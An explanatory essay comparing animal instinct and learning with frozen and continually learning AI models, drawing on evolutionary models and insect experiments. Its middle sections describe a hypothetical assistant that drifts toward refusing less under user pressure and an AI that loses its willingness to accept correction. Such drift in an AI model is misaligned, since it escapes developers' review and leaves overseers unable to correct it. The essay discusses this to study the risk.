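# Instinct and lifetime learning as models for frozen and continually learning AI

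## Fixed and learned behaviour, in animals and in AI

An animal's behaviour has two main sources, instinct and lifetime learning. Instinct is behaviour that develops reliably in a species without the individual having to learn it by trial or teaching. Lifetime learning changes an individual's behaviour through its own experience. The distinction is relevant to artificial intelligence because developers fix most AI models after training and release them in that state, so the models don't learn while in use. Many developers would like models that do.

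A salamander raised away from water until long after its siblings have begun to swim will swim as well as they do on its first attempt. LibreTexts' *Innate Behavior*, a page of an open biology textbook, gives this as an example of a response built into the species. A solitary wasp, however, has to learn where its nest is, because it cannot inherit the location.

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes a similar contrast between two versions of an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Developers train the first version in January and then stop. It has no information about a software library released in March, and it repeats a mistake on one team's code however often the team corrects it. The second version changes whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects one of its suggestions. It can learn the new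 library and the team's conventions, but after six months it is no longer the program that safety testers examined.

### Closed and open programs

Learning is one form of phenotypic plasticity, the capacity of one genotype (an organism's set of genes) to produce different traits in different environments. Other forms change the body's structure. *Development evolving* (Blumberg, 2016) describes Faith, a dog born with short, useless forelimbs who learned to walk upright on her hind legs. Her spine also showed plasticity, growing into a curve that moved her centre of mass forward and made upright walking possible.

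The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr's distinction between closed and open programs is the most useful one here. A program, in his sense, is coded information that exists before a behaviour starts and guides it towards a goal. *The Idea of Teleology* (Mayr, 1992) defines a closed program as one whose complete instructions are in the DNA. An open program has room for information that the animal acquires during its life through learning, conditioning or other experience. Mayr thought that closed programs control most instinctive behaviour in insects and lower invertebrates, and that open programs control most behaviour in higher animals. His best-known example is the gosling, whose program provides for following a parent. Early experience determines what the gosling follows, so it may follow a human.

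So an open program already fixes much of the behaviour. The gosling's tendency to follow is innate, and it learns only whom to follow. Mayr inferred his programs from behaviour, and he granted that biologists knew too little about their molecular basis to call them more than "innate or partly innate".

Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the modern study of animal behaviour, drew an absolute line between innate and learned behaviour. According to *The Instinct Concept of the Early Konrad Lorenz* (Brigandt, 2004), he allowed no transitions between instinctive and experience-based components, either in an individual's development or in evolution. Later experiments were evidence against this view. Newly hatched ducklings approach their mother's call with no obvious experience of it, but the psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb found that the embryos call from inside the egg, and that these sounds shape their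 hearing in a way the later preference depends on. By changing what the embryos experienced, he could make hatchlings prefer the call of another species.

A newborn rat dropped upside down into warm water normally turns over at once. April Ronca, Jeffrey Alberts and their colleagues flew pregnant rats on the Space Shuttle while the pups' sense of balance was forming, and brought them back two days before they gave birth. Many of these pups sank on their backs without trying to turn over. After a week of ordinary gravity, they righted themselves normally. Blumberg concludes from such work that a behaviour's presence at birth is a very poor guide to how far it depended on the environment.

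He also lists eight things that people mean by "instinct", among them "present at birth", "not learned" and "unchanged once developed". A behaviour can have one of these properties without the others, which is important for AI. A frozen AI model does not change in use, as people expect of instinct, but nearly everything in it was learned in training.

The word "instinct" still names something real. *A critique of pure learning* points out that spiders are born ready to hunt and colts walk within hours, which leaves very little time for practice. Dhein, in *In Defense of Instinct Concepts*, reports that some philosophers and scientists want to give up the word. Their view rests on a consensus, which Dhein accepts, that behaviour develops through complex interactions between the organism, its genes and its experience. Innate and learned are better treated as ends of a range. *Simplification,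 Innateness, and the Absorption of Meaning from Context* suggests one way to place a behaviour on that range, by how quickly and directly it develops and how far it is driven from inside the animal. The definition of instinct given above fits this picture, since a rat pup needs gravity to develop its righting response but does not need trial and error or a teacher.

### How a model learns, stops and adapts

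An artificial neural network consists of many simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another, and together the weights determine how the network responds. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them step by step until the network's outputs become useful. Developers train a large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, first on an enormous body of text and then on how it should behave, often using people's ratings of its answers. Much of what the model will refuse, and how it responds to correction, comes from this second stage.

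Then the developers freeze the model, meaning that they stop changing its weights. They evaluate it and deploy it to users. Because the weights stay fixed, the model that evaluators test is the model that users get. Developers do release improved versions, but they train and test each one before releasing it. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), frozen models are common because updating weights continually is costly and complex.

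A frozen model can still adapt, and much confusion comes from forgetting this. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort the possibilities by where the adaptation is kept:

- **In the current input.** A user pastes the manual of the March library into the conversation, and the assistant then writes correct code for it. This is in-context learning. It disappears when the session ends.
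- **In stored text.** The system writes notes to a file or database and rereads them in later sessions. Chatbots that remember a user's name work this way, and so do agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) that keep written instructions for jobs they have done before.
- **In the weights.** Experience after release changes the numbers themselves, as in the second CodeBot.

Pacchiardi and colleagues count all three as levels of continual learning. The term is more useful if it covers only lasting adaptation, through stored text or changed weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) similarly defines continual learning in agents as updating persistent stored state, weights or both to do better on later tasks while keeping useful earlier abilities.

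Text alone can considerably improve an agent's performance. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a financial database. They scored the model on each task before it could adapt to that task, so any gain had to come from earlier ones. Without memory, it succeeded 28.8% of the time. Letting it reread its own past attempts raised this to 49.4%, with its weights unchanged. Adding weight updates through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earned a reward, raised it to 51.6%. With memory, the agent looked things up less often, but it also frequently skipped inspecting and checking the current task. The weight updates helped restore those checks.

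Stored text can also affect tasks it was not written for. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how a repair rule that an agent wrote after one kind of programming error may enter its instructions for quite different errors through a shared memory. A frozen model that keeps notes can therefore acquire bad habits. These are easier to remove than habits in the weights. An operator can delete a harmful document, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

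Mayr's open program clearly resembles a frozen model that fills in the details from its input and its notes. How far the resemblance goes depends on what training corresponds to in an animal's history, which is disputed.

### Stability against plasticity

The main technical obstacle to letting a network's weights keep changing is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities or habits when the network is trained on something new. The network uses the same weights for many tasks, so adjusting them for a new task disturbs how it handles old ones. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that it remains just as hard to avoid in large language models.

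Protecting a neural network against forgetting tends to make it less able to learn, a conflict known as the trade-off between stability and plasticity. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied maintenance models at Bosch, where there were 25 product configurations over five years. The models had to learn each new configuration while still working for older ones in production, and the machines generated too much data for the company to keep it all and retrain from scratch. Methods designed for continual learning cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives. The trade-off can therefore be eased, at least in a narrow task where the company can tell what good performance is.

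Researchers measure forgetting by testing a model on a task just after it has learned it and again after it has learned everything else. If it scores 70% the first time and 50% the second, it has lost 20 points. The average change across all the earlier tasks is called backward transfer, and a negative value means forgetting. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) applied this kind of test to a model that learned three unrelated subjects in turn: using software tools, finance and biology. One method rewrote the model's instructions without changing its weights. It raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain vanished after the biology stage, which shows that forgetting can occur even when the weights stay fixed. Another method trained the weights while pulling the model towards its own earlier answers, and it finished at or above its starting level in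 all three subjects. The tasks came in only one order, so the ranking of methods calls for some caution.

The same work calls the opposite failure "catastrophic memorizing", in which a model keeps a fact after the world has changed. To test for it, the researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia and separated facts that had changed from facts that had not. A good learner should update the changed facts and keep the rest. The kinds of methods that had kept old knowledge so well across subjects struggled on this test, because their protection against forgetting also made it harder to revise what they had learned.

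### Two questions, and three things that can go out of date

Biologists speak of mismatch when a disposition formed in one environment fails or does harm in another. In an evolutionary trap, for instance, a once reliable cue leads an animal to a harmful choice. The first question about AI is whether a frozen model's dispositions also fail as the world changes after training. The second is whether continual learning can fix this without also changing the model's values.

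Learning may not correct a mismatch between an animal's inherited behaviour and its environment. An animal that repeats whatever brought a reward still relies on an inherited sense of what counts as a reward. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* argues that the mechanisms of learning can themselves be mismatched, and may produce behaviour that obtains the reward but lacks the features that made such learning useful to the animal's ancestors.

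Both questions are too broad unless we specify what has gone out of date. Pacchiardi and colleagues separate factual knowledge, capabilities (what a system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as refuse a request or answer honestly). These are roughly facts, skills and values, though propensities also include style. A model has an outdated fact if it names a former prime minister as the current one, and an outdated skill if it can write code only for a programming interface that nobody uses any more.

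An outdated value is harder to identify. Suppose a model refuses to discuss a software flaw because attackers could exploit it, and keeps refusing years after every affected machine has been scrapped. Its aim of preventing harm may still be good, and its error is the outdated belief that attackers could exploit the flaw. New facts could correct that belief. Suppose instead that people come to think the model should weigh privacy against safety differently. The model could not learn from facts about the world that the new weighting is better. Someone has to make that judgment and have the authority to change the model.

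*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) observes that storing knowledge, procedure and policy together in a neural network's weights couples them too tightly, so an update aimed at one may change another. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which rewarding a "Nerdy" conversational personality made a model more likely to mention goblins. A model's refusals or its willingness to be corrected could shift by accident in the same way.

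Not every shift of that kind is bad. Value drift means a change in what a system pursues or refuses that its developers did not intend or approve. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates it with an example called CodeBot. Users whom CodeBot refuses sometimes reply that they are security professionals, and often they are. If the model learns from user satisfaction, it learns that people who push back are usually legitimate, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less. No one attacked the model or chose this result. If the developers instead studied the same complaints, decided that the model refused too much, and trained and tested a more permissive version, the change would be a correction, even if the model behaved identically. The difference is whether someone responsible examined the change as a whole and would stand by it. User satisfaction cannot replace that review,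 because each user approved only the answer to their own request.

This matters more for a system meant to stay obedient for centuries. A disposition to obey has to specify whom to obey, but companies dissolve, constitutions change, and the signs by which a model recognises a legitimate instruction may become meaningless or easy to forge. A frozen system would still have its original dispositions after all these changes.

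A system that keeps learning could follow such changes, but small risks add up. Suppose it receives one update a year, each update has a 1% chance of destroying its willingness to accept correction, and the damage is never repaired. The chance that this willingness survives 300 years is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Testing each update and restoring the old version after a bad one would improve the odds considerably, provided that the testers can recognise the fault and the system still lets them repair it. People can correct an outdated fact or skill in a system that accepts correction, but they may have no way to restore that acceptance once it is lost.

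## When selection favours fixed behaviour: models and fruit fly experiments

A changing environment can favour learning, but it can also make learned behaviour outdated. If the fruit that is safe today is poisonous tomorrow, a fly that acts on today's experience may do worse than a fly that learned nothing. Whether selection favours learning depends on what changes, how fast it changes, how long the animal lives, and the drawbacks of learning. Biologists have studied this with mathematical models and by breeding insects for dozens of generations under controlled patterns of change.

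### Change between generations and within them

In *Change, Regularity, and Value in the Evolution of Animal Learning* (1991), David Stephens made the central distinction between conditions persisting from parents to offspring and conditions persisting within one animal's life. According to *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning* (Dridi and Lehmann, 2015), he and later theorists concluded that learning evolves when conditions differ between generations but stay predictable within each one.

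If orange is the better fruit for a fly's eggs in every generation, a fly that inherits a preference for orange chooses correctly from its first egg, while a fly that has to learn this wastes eggs on pineapple. If the better fruit varies from one generation to the next but stays the same throughout a fly's life, an inherited preference is often wrong and a little experience is valuable. Learning is useless in the most changeable case, where the better fruit changes every hour, because experience is out of date before the fly can use it.

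In *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) point out that models of learning mean very different things by "change". They illustrate a more exact approach with the flag model, which Dunlap and Stephens developed earlier. It compares certainty (how often one fixed action is best) with reliability (how often experience points to the best action).

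In a simple version, a fly that always makes the same choice is right with probability c. A fly that follows its experience is right with probability r, but learning has a cost, k, on the same scale. Learning pays when

r − k > c.

Let r be 0.8 and k be 0.05, so that learning is worth 0.75. If the fixed choice is right 90% of the time (c = 0.9), the fly should ignore its experience, even though that experience is usually correct, but it should learn if the fixed choice is right only 60% of the time (c = 0.6). Change that lowers c therefore favours learning, while change that lowers r favours the fixed choice. With c at 0.6, the fly should stop learning once r falls below 0.65.

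Dridi and Lehmann doubt that the environment must change between generations for selection to favour learning. In their model, an animal's memory holds a limited number of responses, and selection determines how many places hold innate responses and how many are free for learning. Innate responses are always right, but selection can still favour learning if the world contains far more situations than the memory has places.

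Suppose an animal can face 1,000 situations but has room for only ten responses. If all ten are innate, they cover 1% of the situations, and the animal has to guess in the rest. But suppose it meets the same five situations repeatedly for a while, then moves on to another five. If its ten places are free, it can learn responses to the first five, then later forget them and learn the next. Learning helps here even though the 1,000 situations don't change between generations. An animal with room for all 1,000 innate responses would do best without any learning.

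### Lifetimes too short to learn

Even when there is something valuable to learn, an animal may not live long enough to benefit. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) studies this with a two-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms of a slot machine. One arm always gives a reward of 0. The other arm's mean reward is fixed for the agent's whole life but varies between lives, following a normal distribution with a mean of −1. This second arm is usually worse, but an agent has to try it to find out whether it is better in its own life.

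The arithmetic is easiest if a single pull reveals the uncertain arm's mean, μ. That pull costs 1 on average. Afterwards the agent uses the uncertain arm if μ is above 0 and the safe arm if it is not, so each remaining pull earns E[max(μ, 0)], the average of μ with every negative value counted as 0. In a life of T pulls, exploring pays when

(T − 1) × E[max(μ, 0)] > 1.

If the standard deviation is 1, μ is above 0 in about 16% of lives, and each later pull yields 0.083 on average. Exploring is then worthwhile in lives of 14 pulls or more. If the standard deviation is 0.5, μ is above 0 in only 2.3% of lives, and usually not by much. Each later pull then yields about 0.0042 on average, so exploring is worthwhile only in lives of at least 237 pulls, about 17 times as long.

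In Lange and Sprekeler's full version, payoffs also vary from pull to pull, so the agent needs several pulls to estimate the mean. If this noise is large compared with the differences between lives, the agent may run out of time before it learns enough to benefit. By this reasoning, selection can fix even a response that often fails, if the animal could not find a better one soon enough to use it.

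Lange and Sprekeler found a sharp boundary between conditions where the best strategy is to explore and then commit and conditions where it is to never try the uncertain arm. They then trained artificial neural networks on many such lives, and the trained networks showed the same boundary. Training changed the weights only between lives, so within a life a network could adapt only through its internal activity, which is comparable to in-context learning.

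Chance played a large part close to the boundary. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks from different random starting points, in conditions where learning was only slightly the better strategy. Some networks explored and learned, while the others never tried the uncertain arm. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 behaved similarly. So near the boundary, two developers could use the same training procedure and end up with one model that adapts and one that has a fixed habit.

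Lange and Sprekeler also trained agents to find rewards in a small maze. A small reward was always in the same place, a medium one could be in any of five places, and a large one in any of eleven. Agents with short lives walked to the small reward again and again. Agents with longer lives searched for the medium reward, and those with the longest lives searched for the large one.

These strategies transferred poorly. The more an agent's test lifetime differed from its training lifetime, the less it earned per step. Lange and Sprekeler warn that this matters in robotics, where engineers want a robot to adapt quickly before it damages itself. Training for quick adaptation favours agents that explore too little to find the best behaviour.

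*A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* (Kozielska and Weissing, 2024) found a similar effect of lifespan in simulated evolution. Each simulated animal had a ten-node network that estimated the quality of food from a cue such as colour or smell. Each animal lived for 500 time steps and could spend some of them learning instead of eating. Offspring inherited the parent's original network and learning period, with occasional mutations, but not what the parent had learned.

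When the cue for the best food moved a long way every generation, animals without learning chose no better than at random. When it moved slightly once in 100 generations, they chose about as well as the learners and ate more, because they spent no time learning. Kozielska and Weissing then let the length of the learning period evolve. When the cue moved this slightly and rarely, the period tended to shrink towards zero. Populations whose members lived for only 50 steps lost learning more readily, since each step spent learning was 2% of their lifespan.

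Here too, runs under identical conditions could end differently, and some populations lost learning even though keeping it might have brought them more food. Selection does not reliably lead to the better strategy when its advantage is small.

### Slow and fast adaptation

A population can also adapt so well to present conditions that it loses flexibility it will need later. Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019), in *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against*, modelled this with a simpler form of plasticity than learning. Each individual receives a cue, C, from its environment and develops a trait

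P = a + bC,

where a is an inherited baseline and b measures how strongly the trait responds to the cue. There are ten environments, each with its own cue and its own best trait, and one combination of a and b produces the best trait in all ten. But responsiveness has a cost. Within any single environment, the fittest individual therefore gets the right trait from a alone and has a b of zero.

When the environment changed about every 4,000 generations, the population kept readapting to current conditions. After each change, responsiveness rose at first because it helped to produce the new trait. Selection then adjusted the baseline and removed the responsiveness, which carried a fitness penalty, so the population was unprepared for the next change. When the environment changed every generation, selection did not have time to remove the responsiveness. The population evolved the general rule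 that works in all ten environments, although no individual lived in more than one.

Rago and colleagues tested whether the important factor was the speed of environmental change or the speed of adaptation. They reused the environment that changed every 4,000 generations but made mutations a hundred times smaller. The population again evolved the general rule, though it took much longer. They compare this to machine learning, where a model that changes a lot after each example ends up fitted to the latest one. The same consideration applies to how fast an AI should learn while in use.

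This outcome is possible because the model is built so that one rule fits every environment. The same ten environments keep recurring, and the model never adds one in which the rule fails. Slow adaptation is a good way to keep a general solution if one exists. The outcome also depends on plasticity having some short-term disadvantage, and Rago and colleagues acknowledge that most empirical studies have found no cost of plasticity.

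### Breeding flies that learn

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki tested the evolution of learning directly, in fruit flies from the Swiss city of Basel. *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003) describes the main experiment, which ran for 51 generations. In each of eight populations, 150 flies per generation could lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly during three periods of three hours. In the first period, one of the jellies contained quinine, a bitter chemical that flies avoid. The researchers then replaced both jellies with clean ones. They bred the next generation only from eggs laid in the last period on the flavour that had not been bitter.

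So a fly could leave more offspring by remembering for several hours which fruit to avoid. The bitter fruit alternated every generation, so an inherited preference for one fruit was no help. Within a generation, though, quinine always marked the fruit to avoid. Stephens's theory predicts learning under these conditions. Eight control populations had the same choice of fruit but were never exposed to quinine.

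At first, the quinine had no effect on the flies' later choices. From about generation 15, the selected populations consistently laid more of their eggs on the right fruit than the controls. Mery estimates that by generation 23, their learning would have given them a 15% reproductive advantage. They could also learn to avoid apple or tomato jelly, which had not been used in their selection.

Selection improved an ability the flies already had, making them learn faster and remember longer. The selected flies changed their choices after one 45-minute session with quinine, whereas the controls needed between 135 and 225 minutes, depending on the fruit. After 315 minutes, both groups had learned equally well. The controls forgot within two hours, while the selected flies still remembered after three hours.

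Mery's team then removed the change between generations by breeding new populations only from eggs laid on one fruit, which was orange for some populations and pineapple for others. Half of the populations in each group were exposed to quinine in the other fruit during the first period, and the rest had only their innate preference to guide them. The populations exposed to quinine evolved better learning, even though, on the usual argument, a constant environment should favour instinct and make learning a waste.

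Mery attributes this result to the flies' innate preferences, which were still far from perfect. The flies at first laid 58% of their eggs on orange, and after 23 generations of breeding from eggs laid on orange without quinine, this had risen only to 72%. They still laid many eggs on the wrong fruit, so learning had many errors to correct. The rule r − k > c assumes that an animal can perform the best fixed action, but evolution may need a very long time to produce such an animal.

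Learning also affected how the innate preference evolved. Among flies bred to prefer pineapple, those exposed to quinine evolved a stronger innate preference, laying about 55% of their eggs on pineapple, compared with 47% for those bred without quinine. Exposure to quinine had the opposite effect in flies bred to prefer orange, which evolved a weaker innate preference than those bred without it. Mery suggests that learning can either magnify or hide inherited differences between flies, depending on their starting preferences.

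For generations, the flies bred for pineapple had met quinine only in orange, but they were much better at learning to avoid pineapple. Mery could not explain this result.

In *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, Dunlap and Stephens (2009) tested the two parts of the flag model separately. Over 30 generations of fruit flies, they varied how predictable the best action was and how reliable experience was. Some patterns of change favoured learning and others selected against it, as the model predicts.

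Selection can also affect what an animal learns easily. Rats quickly learn to avoid a sweet drink that came before sickness, but not one that came before a shock to their feet. Psychologists call this prepared learning, and a common explanation is that some associations were more reliable than others in the species' past. Dunlap and Stephens (2014) tested this explanation over 40 generations of flies. They paired quinine with colours and with odours, and made one kind of pairing more reliable than the other.

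*Origins of Knowledge*, a review of research on animals that are independent soon after birth, reports that where odour had been a reliable guide and colour had not, the flies became better at learning from odour and worse at learning from colour. They inherited a readiness to rely on one kind of evidence over another. An animal can therefore be very flexible in its conclusions while its genes largely determine which evidence it bases them on.

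### What learning costs

The value of 0.05 for k in the example above was arbitrary. Researchers have tried to measure how large the real disadvantages of learning are in experiments on insects. Some affect any animal that can learn, whether or not it uses that ability, and others arise only when it learns.

Mery looked for the first kind in fly larvae. He put ten eggs from a selected or control population in a vial with ten eggs from a standard laboratory strain, and counted the survivors. The selected larvae did as well as the controls when food was plentiful, but clearly worse when it was scarce. This handicap appeared before any fly had to choose where to lay, so it did not come from the effort of learning about fruit. Inbreeding is an unlikely cause, because the handicap remained when the selected populations were crossed with one another.

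To measure how using the ability to learn affected egg-laying, Mery gave flies a new lesson every day for 24 days, with quinine alternating between the two fruits. The selected flies gradually laid fewer eggs than flies from the same populations that had nothing to learn, though the decline was strong in only two of the five populations. Daily lessons had no such effect on the controls. Towards the end, the selected populations that still learned well laid fewer eggs than those that learned less well. This looks like a trade-off in how flies use limited energy, but it rests on only five populations.

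Better learning does not always come with detectable drawbacks. In *What are the costs of learning?*, Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019) studied *Nasonia vitripennis*, a parasitic wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae. Over ten generations, they had bred wasps that quickly learned which of two colours was paired with hosts. On a scale from −100 to 100, where 0 means no learned preference, the wasps' average score rose from 23 to 34. The researchers then compared four selected populations with four controls and found no detectable difference in lifespan, body fat, leg length, number of eggs or number of offspring. The selected wasps' better memory after one day also did not come with worse memory later.

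When the researchers stopped selecting some of the populations, their learning slowly declined, which was one indirect sign that better learning reduced the wasps' fitness. After 22 generations, these wasps still learned better than the controls, but less well than wasps that the researchers had continued to select every six or seven generations. A large reduction in fitness should have erased the improvement much faster.

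The wasp results are compatible with the fly results. In flies, Mery saw the larval handicap only when food was short, whereas the wasps lived in comfortable conditions with honey and water. The wasp study could also have missed a moderate disadvantage. At any given age, the selected wasps died at 1.22 times the rate of the controls, with a margin of error from 0.88 to 1.69. The two experiments support the conclusion that the ability to learn can bring a disadvantage, which may be small and may appear only under stress.

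The computer scientist Peter Turney lists energy among the trade-offs between instinct and learning, but it may not be the main disadvantage of learning. An animal performs badly while it learns, and it may learn something false. Liefting and colleagues suggest that these disadvantages could matter more than the upkeep of a nervous system, especially for short-lived insects. Like Dunlap and Stephens (2016) in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*, they call for more attention to these disadvantages.

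### From selection to design

AI models do not breed, and developers decide which ones to train, release and freeze, so the evolutionary models and fruit fly experiments cannot predict whether future AI systems will keep learning. They are more useful for deciding whether a system should keep learning, because whether a fixed response works better than a learned one does not depend on who or what chooses between them. Some of the drawbacks of learning differ, however. Larval starvation has no counterpart in AI, but learning in use takes computing power, may cause forgetting and requires developers to test the changed model again.

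Lange and Sprekeler's work is the closest to AI because it used training instead of natural selection. All their networks had fixed weights during a life, but only some learned. A frozen model may become as rigid as an instinct if its training tasks are too short or too uniform to reward exploration. Their networks were tiny, and the exact boundary they found will not apply to a large language model. But developers who train an agent on short tasks and then leave it to work for months have good reason to check whether it still explores when it should.

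A series of frozen models, each replacing the last, can also be compared to an evolving population. Kozielska and Weissing's populations without learning got worse at choosing food after each change, then recovered over the following generations as selection altered the inherited networks. Successive frozen models can keep up with a changing world in a similar way if the world changes little between releases. This doesn't help a single system that has to run for centuries without a successor.

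The rule r − k > c suggests treating facts and values differently. When a software library changes, code that uses an old command may fail every time, so c is close to zero. Error messages reveal the mistake at once, so r is high. A model should clearly learn here.

Suppose a model's trained refusals are right 90% of the time, and user complaints point to the right answer 80% of the time. With k at 0.05, the model does better to keep its trained policy and ignore the complaints. If circumstances change until the policy is right only 60% of the time, it does better to learn from the complaints. The threshold is 75%, and someone has to notice when the policy's accuracy falls below it.

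This is hard to measure for values. Researchers can judge a fly's choice by counting its surviving offspring, but they have no comparable way to judge whether a model was right to refuse a request. Complaints may also become less reliable once users discover that complaining works, which would lower r just when the model was relying on them. Prepared learning suggests a partial remedy, in which a model would learn readily from sources such as technical documentation and hardly at all from user pressure. Someone would still have to choose those sources well, and the choice could go out of date.

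The rule also treats all errors as equally bad. A fly that picks the wrong fruit loses some eggs, but an AI system that loses its willingness to accept correction may never regain it. This is a reason to make that willingness fixed even when r − k is somewhat higher than c, but the reason is weaker if the fixed system would permanently obey the wrong people.

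## How instincts fail: laboratory tests and field records

The evidence that instinct is brittle comes mainly from experiments that interrupt an animal partway through a routine or give it a false cue, and from field records of what happens after people change an animal's surroundings. In both, animals have persisted in useless or harmful behaviour, but they have also been more flexible than the best-known stories suggest.

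### Eggs, red bellies and a striped rod

In 1938, Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen described how a greylag goose retrieves an egg that has rolled out of her nest. She looks at the egg, stretches her neck over it and rolls it back with the underside of her beak. If someone takes the egg away while she is rolling it, she keeps drawing her head back towards the nest. Biologists call such a sequence a fixed action pattern because, once triggered, the animal carries it through to the end.

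Müller remarks in *The Foundations of Cognition* that a goose will treat a surprising variety of objects as eggs. Tinbergen (1948) writes in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* that gulls and many other ground-nesting birds will try to incubate almost any rounded object, whatever its colour and across a very wide range of sizes.

A goose that keeps moving after its egg disappears may not be following a fixed programme. Mindreadings' *Fixed Action Pattern* simulates a goose that steers the egg by continuous feedback, and the simulated goose also keeps moving when the egg disappears. The test therefore can't distinguish an animal running through a stored sequence from one still trying to correct an error.

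Tinbergen explained the birds' poor discrimination by proposing that an innate response depends on only a few features of a situation, which he called sign stimuli. The animal may perceive the other features, but they don't affect the response. He tested this on the three-spined stickleback, a small fish whose males turn red underneath in spring and defend territories. He and his colleagues placed models with and without red bellies, one at a time, in more than 20 territories. Males attacked the red models much more fiercely, even when these were crude, and lifelike models without red had little effect. Posture also mattered, as males attacked a model held head down but courted the same model held head up. They also courted a rough dummy with a swollen belly, like that of a female full of eggs, but showed little interest in a real dead stickleback with a normal belly.

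If an animal responds to a few features, an artificial object can exaggerate them. A herring gull has a yellow bill with a red patch near the tip, and its chicks peck at the patch to be fed. The ornithologist Friedrich Goethe showed two chicks a stuffed gull's head with the natural patch and another whose patch he had painted yellow. They pecked 66 times at the first head and 26 times at the second. In 1950, Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck reported that chicks pecked faster at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes at the end than at a parent's bill, though the rod looked nothing like a gull. Selection had presumably never acted against this preference, because no parent has such a bill.

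According to a news report reproduced in Blipfoto's *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, Tinbergen used a follow-up test of red and black spots to correct his original gull data, which reduced the chicks' apparent preference for colours other than red. He was open about this at first, but his books of 1951 and 1953 presented the result as if he had never adjusted it. The red spot does matter to chicks, though. Velando, Kim and Noguera (2013), in *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot*, found that even natural variation in its size strongly affects how intensely they beg.

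### The digger wasp

A digger wasp paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside, then comes out and pulls it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. In the engineer Dean Wooldridge's 1963 version, one wasp did this forty times and never pulled the cricket straight in. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish", from the wasp's genus, *Sphex*, for mindless behaviour that only looks intelligent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story for about thirty years.

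Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the story to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who did move one wasp's cricket forty times. But Fabre also tested a second colony of the same species. After two or three repetitions, a wasp there seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in, and her neighbours sooner or later did the same. Wasps at another site repeated the routine every time. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a wasp of a related species on three days, and each time she abandoned the routine after four to seven repetitions. Wooldridge's probable source described the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's, but Wooldridge left it out. He also omitted Fabre's name, which made the story harder to check.

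The most systematic test Keijzer found was Jane Brockmann's, published in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps up to 15 times each. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, ten broke the routine by pulling the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. The rigid behaviour therefore exists, but only 39% of the wasps kept it up throughout.

The routine may also be more useful than it looks. Walter Teschner noticed that some digger wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, so that they come out facing their prey. Such a wasp can't skip the visit unless she learns to turn at the entrance instead. Brockmann thought that putting the prey back in position before pulling it in stops it from getting stuck in the tunnel. One of Teschner's wasps nested on a steep slope, and her caterpillar slid away six times as she turned round. On the seventh attempt,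 she gripped it by the middle instead of the front, held it above the hole, and braked it with her legs while she turned.

The same kinds of wasp are flexible in other parts of their work. Jeremy Field, Charlie Savill and William Foster studied wild digger wasps on a heath in Surrey and found that they could remember up to nine nests, the University of Cambridge reports. The wasps fed their young in order of age and waited longer before returning to any that had already received more food. Only 1.5% of 1,293 food deliveries went to another female's nest, according to LBC. Mistakes were more likely when a mother had more offspring or when a death changed the feeding order, according to the University of Exeter.

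A fixed routine can depend on learned information. *Induced parental care in a poison frog* describes how tadpoles on a frog's back set off a standard sequence in which the frog travels to a pool, inspects it, leaves the tadpoles there and returns home. The frog uses long-term memory to find the pool. Calling a whole animal rigid or flexible is therefore misleading, because one step of a task may be nearly fixed while the next may depend on memory.

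### What experience adds

In 1953, the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked the concept of instinct itself in *A Critique of Konrad Lorenz's Theory of Instinctive Behavior*. Researchers often raised an animal alone and called whatever it could still do innate. Lehrman objected that isolation removes only some kinds of experience. Tinbergen's evidence included a male stickleback that had grown up alone and still responded normally to a red belly. This fish had never encountered another stickleback, but it had plenty of experience of light, water, food and its own movements. Lehrman thought the word "innate" discouraged researchers from asking how a behaviour develops. Gottlieb's later work supported him by showing that duck embryos' own calls shape their preferences after hatching.

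Jack Hailman studied pecking in gull chicks, a classic example of instinct. For *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*, he counted how often chicks in the field pecked at coloured cardboard heads, a method he adapted from Tinbergen and Perdeck. In *How an Instinct is Learned* (1969), he concluded that the pecking is not fully developed at hatching and that its normal development depends strongly on the chick's experience. Inexperienced chicks peck at many different objects. They improve quickly, which probably helps them recognise their parents and find food while competing with their siblings. A newly hatched chick's eager pecking at a striped rod is therefore a poor guide to how an older chick would behave.

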